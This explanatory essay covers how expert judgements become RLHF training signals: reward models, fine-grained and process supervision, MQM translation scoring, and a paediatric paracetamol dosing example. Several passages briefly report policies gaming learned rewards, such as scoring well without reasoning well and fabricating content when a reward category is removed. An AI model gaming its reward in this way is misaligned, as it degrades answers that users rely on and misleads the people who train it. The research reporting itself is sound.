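# What Expert Feedback Must Tell a Trainer, and Whether Reward Models Keep It

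## How an expert's judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output. Engineers use it when a goal is hard to write as a formula. Nobody has an equation for sound medical advice, but a physician can usually pick the better of two pieces of advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to learn a goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. ChatGPT later made the method famous. In language models today, RLHF is one part of "post-training", which turns a model that continues web text into one that answers questions. The other main parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

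Almost anyone can judge everyday chat, but medicine, law and engineering need an expert, meaning someone with the domain knowledge to judge whether an answer is right and how much harm a wrong one could do. An expert notices a good deal while reading an answer, and the usual method records very little of it. How much that matters depends on what the trainer (the people and the algorithm that turn feedback into changes in a model) could have done with the rest.

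### From a comparison to a trained policy

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, so the trainer can sample two different answers to the same prompt. An expert reads both and marks the better one. This mark is a binary label, a judgement with two possible values, in this case "A is better" or "B is better". Other binary labels record whether an answer is acceptable.

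The trainer then uses a large set of these labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the trainer has the policy write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the final stage used another 31,000.

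Putting a reward model between the expert and the policy has practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the trainer can build it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score answers that no person has read. The last advantage matters a lot with experts, because their time is expensive and the policy may produce far more answers than they could review.

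Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

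Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward model's score for answer $y$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 88%.

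The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and a positive score does not mean that an answer is acceptable.

To train the reward model, the trainer calls the preferred answer $y_c$ (chosen) and the other one $y_r$ (rejected), and minimises this loss, averaged over all the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

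The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the expert's choice. It is 0.69 if the model scores the two answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Minimizing the average loss makes the whole set of recorded choices as probable as the reward model can make it.

In the last stage the trainer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

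$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution is from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Lambert says the penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy trained to raise its scores without restraint ends up over-optimised. In the standard setup, the reward model also gives a single score to the whole answer, even when only one sentence in a long answer is bad.

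Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It aims at the same objective as training with a reward model, and the expert still chooses between two answers.

### Four answers about paracetamol

Suppose a parent asks a language model how much paracetamol to give, by mouth and in one dose, to a child who weighs 20 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram the dose is 300 mg. This agrees with HSE's *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (2024), a guide for prescribers from Ireland's Health Service Executive. Its table lists 12.5 ml of the 120 mg/5 ml liquid for a 20 kg child, which works out at 300 mg, every four to six hours and at most four times in 24 hours. (HSE warns that these figures may differ from those on the packet. The case is here to illustrate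 feedback and is no substitute for a pharmacist.)

A good answer would give the dose and warn against taking more than four doses in 24 hours, counting every product that contains paracetamol. A physician reviews four answers that don't meet this standard.

| Answer | Dose | Warning | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,000 mg | Present | The dose is ten times too high |
| B | 300 mg | Present | The drug's name appears as "paracetmol" |
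| C | 300 mg | Missing | A parent could give too many doses |
| D | 300 mg | Present | It adds that the dose is "certain to be right for every child of this weight" |

The faults are all realistic. *Paracetamol*, a drug monograph for staff at Perth Children's Hospital, warns that mix-ups between milligrams and millilitres of the intravenous form have caused tenfold overdoses in young children. It also puts the usual daily maximum at 60 mg/kg, or 1,200 mg for this child, so answer A recommends two and a half times that amount in a single dose. Doses above the recommended range can damage the liver.

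The NHS gives parents much the same warning that C leaves out: wait at least four hours between doses, give no more than four doses in 24 hours, and get medical advice after an extra dose. As for D, under the same Perth Children's Hospital monograph, doctors should base the dose on ideal body weight in overweight children and consider a lower dose in a child with liver disease. A dose of 300 mg is the right answer to the parent's question as asked, but it isn't right for every child who weighs 20 kg.

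### What the record leaves out

Say the physician compares A with B and picks B. The trainer stores the prompt, B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one. Later the policy produces a copy of B with the drug's name spelt correctly, and the physician prefers that copy to B. The trainer stores the prompt, the corrected B as chosen and the original B as rejected.

One of the physician's choices steered a parent away from a dangerous overdose, and the other fixed a typo. The physician knew this difference but had no way to record it, so the two records have the same form and go into the same loss. If the reward model starts out scoring both members of each pair equally, each record contributes a loss of 0.69 and pushes the two scores apart equally strongly.

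The texts do differ, and the reward model receives them as input, so a model that has learned some pharmacology might identify the first pair as the serious one. But that knowledge would not have come from the label, and supplying it was much of the reason for hiring a physician. How much a reward model can infer from many such pairs is a separate and partly empirical question.

*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) makes a more basic objection: ranking one output above another reveals little about the quality of either, or about how to improve them. In the paracetamol case, for example, if B had recommended 2,000 mg, the physician would still have preferred it to A, and the trainer would have stored a dangerous overdose as the chosen answer.

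The physician knows at least five things that the record does not contain:

- *Error category*, or what kind of mistake it is and where it lies: A has a wrong number in the dose, and B has a misspelling in the drug's name.
- *Error magnitude*, or how far the answer is from an acceptable one on the quality the error concerns: A's dose is too high by a factor of ten, while B's spelling is one letter short.
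- *Direction of fix*, or which change would improve the answer: A needs a lower number, C needs an added warning, and D needs to lose a phrase.
- *Stakes*, or the cost of one occurrence of the error if someone acts on the answer: A could injure a child, and B's misspelling would cost next to nothing.
- *Expert confidence*, or the probability the physician gives to their own judgement being right: perhaps 99% that A is unacceptable, and 70% that C is.

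### When a distinction matters

The physician could record many other things about an answer, most of them useless to a trainer. A distinction matters to training if two cases that differ only in that respect call for different changes to the policy.

Changing the policy shifts probability among the possible answers to a prompt and to others like it. The changes that two cases need can therefore differ in which answers should gain probability, how much probability should move, and how widely the change should apply. For example, a misspelt drug name needs correcting wherever that name comes up, while a failure to multiply dose by weight needs correcting across all paediatric dosing.

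Suppose the correct dose is 300 mg, and one answer recommends 330 mg while another recommends 270 mg. Both answers have a wrong number in the dose, and both are off by 10%. Suppose the physician also expects the consequences to be equally small and is equally sure about each answer. The answers then differ only in the direction of the fix. The first dose should go down and the second should go up, so direction passes the test. If the physician labels both answers "unacceptable", the trainer learns that both doses are bad but not whether to raise or lower each one.

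Now suppose the physician rejects answer A by clicking a button in one case and by saying "unsafe" aloud in the other. If the system transcribes the word correctly, the policy should change in the same way, so the distinction between clicking and speaking fails the test, even if it matters to the interface's designer.

The test concerns what the policy ought to learn, so a distinction can pass even if no current algorithm uses it. Passing also doesn't show that the information is worth collecting. In practice, the physician may find the five things bundled together. Once you know that an error is a misspelling, for example, you can guess the fix and the stakes with some confidence. Holding everything else equal, as in the 330 and 270 case, lets us check that each one separately affects what the policy ought to learn.

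### How earlier work divided feedback

Education researchers have studied what makes feedback useful for much longer than people who train language models have. Borges and colleagues drew on a review of 15 feedback models from education to build a framework they call FELT, for Feedback, Errors, Learner and Task. They cite an older finding that feedback made learners' performance worse in 38% of the cases analysed.

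FELT sorts the content of feedback into four areas. For answer A, feedback on *learner status* could be "your dose is ten times too high". *Goal* feedback gives the target, 300 mg. *Procedural* feedback gives instructions for the next attempt, such as "multiply the weight by 15 and check the result against the daily limit". *Peripheral* feedback adds background, such as an explanation of what mg/kg means. Ten other dimensions describe the form and scope of the message, including how finely it divides the answer, how much of the answer it covers, which criteria it applies and whether it is positive or negative. The framework is theoretical, and Borges and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed that all ten dimensions affect how models respond.

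FELT gives Errors two properties, type and severity. Type is close to error category. To illustrate severity, Borges and colleagues contrast the claim that Marie Curie was a German philosopher with the claim that she won one Nobel Prize (she won two). Both are false, but the first is much further from the truth. This difference in magnitude does not determine how much harm believing the claim would do, since a small error in a drug dose may do more harm than a large error about Curie. The five-part division therefore splits severity into magnitude and stakes. It also treats the expert's confidence separately, whereas FELT includes only the general reliability of the source.

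Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, came at the problem from the design of interactive systems, including robots. They surveyed 141 papers and settled on nine dimensions. The physician's choice of B over A fits into them like this:

| Dimension | What it separates | The choice of B over A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Evaluating, instructing, describing, or no intent | Evaluating |
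| Expression form | Direct input, or a signal that needs interpreting | Direct |
| Engagement | Volunteered, or given on request | On request |
| Target relation | One item alone, or several compared | Compared |
| Content level | A specific output, a feature, or the context of the feedback | Specific outputs |
| Target actuality | Something observed, or something imagined | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | From a single step to behaviour overall | Whole answers |
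| Choice set size | Two options, several, or infinitely many | Two |
| Exclusivity | The only source of reward, or one of several | The only source |

Choosing the corrected B over B gets the same nine entries. These dimensions describe how a person gives feedback and what the feedback refers to, both of which the builder of a feedback system must decide. The five-part division describes what the expert found out about the error.

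The two partly overlap. Feedback with instructive intent usually indicates how to fix a mistake, and feedback on a single step helps locate it. Engagement can also indirectly indicate how serious the mistake was. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to ignore a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a click tends to mean a very positive or very negative reaction, so an unprompted complaint is some evidence of a serious error.

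The largest disagreement is over confidence. Metz and colleagues treat a person's uncertainty as part of "definiteness", one of seven qualities for judging feedback, along with others such as the effort it takes to give, rather than as a dimension. That makes sense for comparing interfaces. The test for training groups confidence with the content, because a verdict the physician is sure of should change the policy more than the same verdict offered as a hunch.

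## Error category: what kind of mistake it is, and where

For the category of answer A's error, the physician would record its kind (a wrong number) and its place (the sentence that gives the dose). The same record would fit a dose of 330 mg, since category leaves out the size of the error. (Some schemes store the two together. MQM, a standard for grading translations, puts a severity weight beside each category.)

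Category also differs from cause. The policy might have produced 3,000 mg by multiplying 15 by 20 incorrectly or by using a false figure of 150 mg per kilogram. These causes need different fixes, because bad arithmetic would affect doses of many drugs, while the false figure would affect only answers about paracetamol. A physician who sees only "3,000 mg" can't tell which cause produced it. If the answer shows its working, though, the cause appears as an earlier error with its own location, such as the line "15 × 20 = 3,000".

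Suppose the physician gives 6 out of 10 to both answer C, with its missing warning, and answer D, with its false certainty. A trainer who has only the scores, without the error categories, must treat the two answers alike. Yet the correction to C should carry over to other drugs with a daily limit, and the correction to D to any subject where the policy states a general rule as certain, including tax law and bicycle repair. If the trainer responded to C by making the policy's claims more cautious, its answers would still lack the warning.

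### One score for five sentences

Location matters most when the rest of the answer is good. Suppose the policy writes:

1. Paracetamol relieves pain and fever.
2. A child who weighs 20 kg can take 3,000 mg by mouth.
3. Wait at least four hours between doses.
4. Give no more than four doses in 24 hours.
5. Count every product that contains paracetamol.

Only sentence 2 of the answer is wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the trainer compares the answer's score with the policy's average score. If the answer scored above average, the trainer raises the probability of every word in it, and if the answer scored below average, the trainer lowers their probability. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which words made the answer better or worse.

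If the physician rejects the answer outright, the trainer makes all five sentences less likely, including the four-dose limit that might keep a child safe. Suppose instead that the score is the number of right sentences minus the number of wrong ones, and the policy's average score is 0. This answer scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the trainer makes all five sentences more likely, including the overdose. With a label for each sentence, the trainer could lower the probability of only sentence 2, which contains the overdose.

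Averaging over many answers repairs some of this. Suppose the policy gets each of the five sentences right half the time, independently of the others. When sentence 2 gives the wrong dose, the whole answer still scores above 0 if at least three of the other four sentences are right. This happens in 5 cases out of 16, so the trainer makes a wrong dose more likely about 31% of the time that one appears. The influence of the other sentences cancels out in the long run and the policy learns the right dose, but it needs more answers than it would with sentence labels. Many trainers also use a second model that predicts the final score from the text so far. This helps divide the credit, though the second model also has to learn from whole-answer scores.

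### Three kinds of error, three reward models

An early demonstration that finer labels help came from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained a small language model to answer questions from Wikipedia passages, and paid crowd workers to mark the errors in its answers. The workers had passed a screening task but weren't subject experts. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, used three groups of errors, each with its own unit of text:

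| Errors | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

A separate reward model learned to detect each group. The models for irrelevance and for facts gave +1 to a clean unit and −1 to a unit with an error. The model for missing information scored the whole answer, having learned from pairs in which one answer covered more of the relevant material. The trainer then added the rewards up with weights. In the notation of the previous section, the reward at token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) was

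$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three groups of errors and $j$ over the units of text for that group. $T_j^k$ is the last token of unit $j$, so each reward applies at the end of its unit. $R_k$ is the reward model's output, and the weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for irrelevance, 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for missing information. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A relevant but false sentence with no commas would receive 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its final token, before the penalty.

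Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on a single preference reward. Workers who checked answers to 200 test questions found fewer factual errors and less irrelevance under the fine-grained rewards. They judged those answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The margin was smaller for overall quality, with 30.5% better and 24.5% worse. That is 61 questions against 49, a gap that chance could easily produce. The baseline was also weak, because the preference reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence that marking particular errors reduces them, but much weaker evidence that people like the resulting answers more.

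Another of their experiments isolates the effect of location, because it had only one kind of error, toxic language. The trainer scored text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, either once at the end or after every sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity. Training on whole-text scores cut the measured toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training on sentence scores cut it to 0.081.

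Wu and colleagues chose the units of text in the table after a test in which two workers labelled each of 300 answers. The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained an error, so the reward models were trained on these larger units. The agreement figures are raw percentages, which slightly overstate the workers' consistency because they include agreement by chance. The workers marked 75% of answers as incomplete, and two people ticking that box at random at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 85% agreement is respectable but not impressive.

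### Labels on steps of reasoning

A mathematical solution may run to dozens of lines, and one mistake can invalidate everything after it. Researchers distinguish outcome supervision, which labels the final result, from process supervision, which labels individual steps. A process reward model learns from step labels to score each step. These labels record little more than where an error is. They might mark step 7 as wrong, for example, without recording whether the mistake is in the algebra, the logic or the reading of the question.

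The best-known early result comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people labeled the steps of solutions written by a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a valid but unhelpful move. The labelers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution and produced 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels then picked from many solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

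The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes them harder to compare. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on identical solutions graded by the same judge. Some were trained with labels that gave the location of the first mistake, and others with labels that showed only that a mistake existed. The models trained with the location did better at every amount of data tested. This comes close to isolating the value of location, but only for a reward model that picks among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately left out the next stage, in which a trainer uses the scores to improve the policy that writes the solutions.

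### Whether the advantage has lasted

That omission mattered. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba trained process reward models on step labels from three sources. They tested whether each model could find the first wrong step in a solution, and whether it could pick a correct solution out of eight.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Picking from eight solutions |
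| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| No reward model, most common answer | none | not tested | 66.2% |

The F1 score here combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Labels from sampled completions come from having a model finish the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as right if any of the eight reaches the correct final answer. This is cheap, but a model can reach a correct answer from a wrong step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes how this problem grows with newer models that correct their own mistakes, since a later correction can make the original mistake look sound.

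Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, but they brought no gain in picking solutions. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A test that grades only the final answer counts these solutions as successes, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for accepting them. The difference would matter to a physician, because faulty reasoning that happens to give one child the right dose may give the next child a wrong one.

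*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a policy trained on a learned model's rewards finds ways to score well without reasoning well. The team still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and it cautioned that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. Defining a step remains difficult. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), most systems cut the text at line breaks or similar markers, and a badly placed cut can lead the reward model to penalise valid reasoning.

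Theory also gives a reason to doubt that location is indispensable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. However, in the analysis of a thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a solution of $n$ steps needs about $n/\ln n$ times fewer examples if the labels give the location, which is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

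The two results can both be true, since a polynomial factor can easily be as large as 6.7. They also match the five-sentence example, where a single score eventually led to the right lesson. Whether that delay matters depends on who supplies the labels. A program can check a million final answers overnight, so a laboratory may not care about a sevenfold saving, but a hospital paying physicians to read answers would.

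Much of the work from 2026 tries to locate errors without paying people to mark them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. Training rewards only the whole-solution verdict, but it also improves the step verdicts when a correct overall verdict depends on checking the steps. *GRAIL* (2026) uses no step labels and derives a weight for each token from the policy's own gradients. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes step scores are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of a checked final answer.

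All this requires an outcome that can be checked, which most expert questions lack. No program can confirm, for example, that an answer to a worried parent was sound. Mathematical proofs pose the same problem because they have no final number to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, software that checks formal proofs line by line, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so an expert would still have to mark where the error is.

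The most direct recent test on ordinary prose is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in a model's answers and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote its answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and each before-and-after pair became training data. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons of the same answers. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 73% of comparisons.

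The result favours span labels, with some uncertainty. The experiment used 277 annotated answers and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks, or with the highlights but without the reasons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the location, the kind of error, or the rewriting.

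### Errors that don't fit the list

Omissions are awkward for any definition that includes location. Answer C lacks a warning, and the physician can't highlight words that aren't there. For an omission, "where" has to mean the whole answer or the place in a source where the missing fact appears. Wu and colleagues attached missing information to the whole answer and asked workers to mark the sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. In their dataset, 75% of the answers had an omission. Marking sentences works if there is a source to point to. A physician who answers from training and experience would have to name the missing item instead, so the feedback would already include the fix.

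Other errors fit two categories, such as Answer D's claim of certainty, which is both false and overconfident. Wu and colleagues told workers to give each span one label, following a fixed order that put irrelevance ahead of factual error. Workers therefore labeled a passage that was both off-topic and false as off-topic only. Because nobody had checked the facts in such passages, the researchers had to leave those sentences out when they trained the reward model for facts. The same order would be dangerous in a medical answer, because a false dose mentioned in passing for a different drug would be labeled only as irrelevant.

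CH-Wang and colleagues took the looser approach. Their annotators could let highlights overlap and tick several reasons per passage, and they ticked 3.8 on average. This keeps both facts about answer D. But when several annotators marked the same answers, their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers don't take this as a sign of real disagreement, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, and one might well have endorsed what another marked. For the same reason, a trainer shouldn't assume that an unmarked passage is clean, which is the assumption behind the +1 rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF.

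How many error categories to use is partly an engineering question. The workers in that study chose among five labels for faulty text, and the researchers merged these into two according to whether a reader needs the source passages to spot the error. This split suits a reward model, which either receives the passages or doesn't. It also means that a repeated sentence and an irrelevant one get the same penalty, although the policy should learn different things from them.

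A more serious objection is that a fixed list gives the physician no way to report errors nobody anticipated. Suppose an answer gives the dose as "0.3 g". It is true, relevant and complete, but a tired parent could easily misread it. With only the three groups of errors above, the physician would have to put this fault in the wrong category or leave the answer unmarked. An unmarked answer earns full reward, so training would encourage the model to write doses this way.

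An experiment that Wu and colleagues ran for another purpose shows what can happen when a category is missing from the list. They removed one reward model at a time, in effect deleting its category. Without the model for irrelevance, the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179, and the policy began copying large parts of the source passages. Without the model for facts, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. In both cases it moved towards behaviour that the remaining rewards did not penalise. A plain comparison is less prone to this problem, because the physician can prefer "300 mg" to "0.3 g" without having a name for the fault.

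The usual remedy for gaps in a list is to let experts write down what is missing. CH-Wang and colleagues built their list from such comments. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words, and the researchers sorted these comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The final form kept an "Other" box with room for text. The researchers expect tasks such as tutoring or therapy to need new lists, which the same method could supply.

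This answers the objection only if someone reads the box and revises the list. Even then, the older labels are out of date, because answers that passed before "easily misread" became a category were never checked for it. Keeping the overall verdict alongside the categories gives some protection. If a physician rejects an answer but ticks none of the listed errors, either the physician was careless or the list is missing an error, and the trainer can ask which.

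## Error magnitude: how wrong the answer is

Error magnitude is the distance between an answer and an acceptable one. If the correct dose is 300 mg, answers of 330 mg and 3,000 mg belong to the same error category and differ only in magnitude. The first is 30 mg too high, and the second is 2,700 mg too high.

Magnitude differs from stakes, though the two are easy to confuse. A quiz answer that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 3,300 metres instead of 330 is wrong by the same factor as a dose of 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg, but the worst result of the quiz error is a lost point. Magnitude also differs from expert confidence, since a physician can be certain that 301 mg is above the calculated dose and equally certain that the difference is tiny.

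Preference strength mixes all three. Suppose an expert reports a "strong" preference for the tower's true height over 3,300 metres, for the exact dose of a risky heart drug over a dose 10% too high, and for "paracetamol" over "paracetmol". The preference about the tower may be strong because the error is large, the one about the heart drug because a small error could kill, and the one about spelling because there is no room for doubt. A trainer who sees only the word "strong" can't tell which. (Asking how much money the better answer is worth has the same problem.)

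Magnitude affects what the policy should learn even when the stakes are negligible. Suppose the policy sometimes gives the tower's height as 340 metres and sometimes as 3,300. With only the label "wrong", the trainer makes both answers less likely. If the trainer knows the sizes of the errors, it can also move probability from 3,300 towards 340, so that a policy that never learns the exact height at least ends up close. This assumes that a smaller error is better than a larger one, which isn't always true, since a phone number with one wrong digit is as useless as a random one.

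### What arithmetic a scale permits

Trainers will want to average the numbers experts give for the size of an error, but some kinds of numbers can't be averaged safely.

| Scale | What its numbers mean | What you can do with them | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order only | Rank, count, take a median | "Good", "poor", "dangerous" |
| Interval | Equal steps are equal differences | Also subtract and average | Temperature in Celsius |
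| Ratio | Zero means none of the quantity | Also say "ten times as large" | Milligrams above the right dose |

The scores in a Bradley-Terry reward model behave like an interval scale, because only the differences between them matter. Ratings from 1 to 5 are usually ordinal, so the step from 5 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 1.

Suppose a physician rates doses from 1 to 5, gives a 5 to the correct 300 mg, a 3 to a dose 30 mg out and a 1 to a dose 2,700 mg out. Two policies each answer three questions:

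| | Ratings | Average rating | Distance from 300 mg | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 30, 30 and 30 mg | 30 mg |
| Policy 2 | 5, 5, 1 | 3.7 | 0, 0 and 2,700 mg | 900 mg |

Policy 2 has the better average rating, but its average error is 30 times as large. Using medians, which are legitimate on an ordinal scale, doesn't correct the ranking, because Policy 2 also has the higher median. Neither does comparing the policies question by question, because Policy 2 wins two times out of three. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that comparisons favour policies with high median performance rather than high average performance.

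Experts can record the size of a dosing error in milligrams, but most qualities of an answer have no such unit. Translation researchers have worked hardest on measuring errors without one.

### How translators put a number on an error

Two European research projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) between 2012 and 2018 as a general framework for marking translation errors. The version that most machine-translation researchers now use comes from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. A professional translator highlights each error in a segment, usually a sentence, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (such as the format of names and currencies), with a separate label for text too garbled to analyse. Major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar, minor errors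 are smaller imperfections, and neutral marks record the translator's personal taste. Each error then receives a weight:

| Error | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Garbled text ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

The segment's score is the sum of the weights, averaged over the translators who marked it. Suppose a sentence has a major mistranslation, an awkward phrase and the wrong style of quotation mark. A translator who marks all three gives it 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second marks only the mistranslation and gives it 5. A third also marks only the mistranslation, but calls it minor and gives it 1. The final score is the average, 4.03. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

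The weights make a large difference. In the English-German data that Freitag and colleagues collected, punctuation accounted for 20% of all marked errors but under 2% of the penalty points for machine translations. Mistranslation accounted for 33% of errors and 53% of the points.

Adding up weights treats severity as a ratio scale, on which one major error is exactly as bad as five minor ones. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the ability to tell them apart. This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it gives a trainer no measurement of how much worse a major error is than a minor one.

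Other researchers have chosen other numbers. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, again after a test of ranking stability, while *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25. A sentence with one critical error is better than a sentence with three major ones under the 1-5-10 weights (10 points against 15) and worse under the 1-5-25 weights (25 against 15). *LQM* also adjusts for length:

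$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i}{L}\right)\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the weight of error $i$ and $L$ is the number of words. One major error in a 20-word sentence gives 75. One critical error gives 0, and so do two, which means the formula can't separate bad from worse at the bottom of the scale.

MQM severity doesn't measure magnitude alone, either. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" level because its definition often depends on context, and much of that context is what would happen if someone relied on the text. But in the instructions reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a major error is one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text hard to read or "decreases usability", so severity still partly reflects consequences. The low weight for punctuation reflects a third consideration, how easily software can fix the error.

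A severity scale with more levels would preserve more of the differences in error size, if the later stages used them. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses translations whose errors annotators rated on a five-level severity scale. To get standard MQM scores, it merges levels 2 and 3 into "minor" and levels 4 and 5 into "major", and drops level 1, which covers negligible or arguable errors.

### Experts and crowds rank translations differently

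Freitag and colleagues tested their scheme on the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They used 1,418 English-German and 2,000 Chinese-English segments, each in ten versions, including two or three human translations. Three translators from a pool of six marked each version, producing more than 100,000 marked segments. The researchers also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators, and compared all the results with the competition's original ratings.

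These are the ranks of four of the Chinese-English versions:

| Version | Competition's crowd workers | Crowd, 0–6 rating | Professionals, 0–6 rating | Professionals, MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The competition's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last, behind eight machines. Under MQM it came second, with 3.62 penalty points compared with 5.03 for the best machine. In the English-German results, a human translation written to paraphrase as freely as possible came last of ten in the original ratings and third under MQM. Those original ratings came from a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to check.

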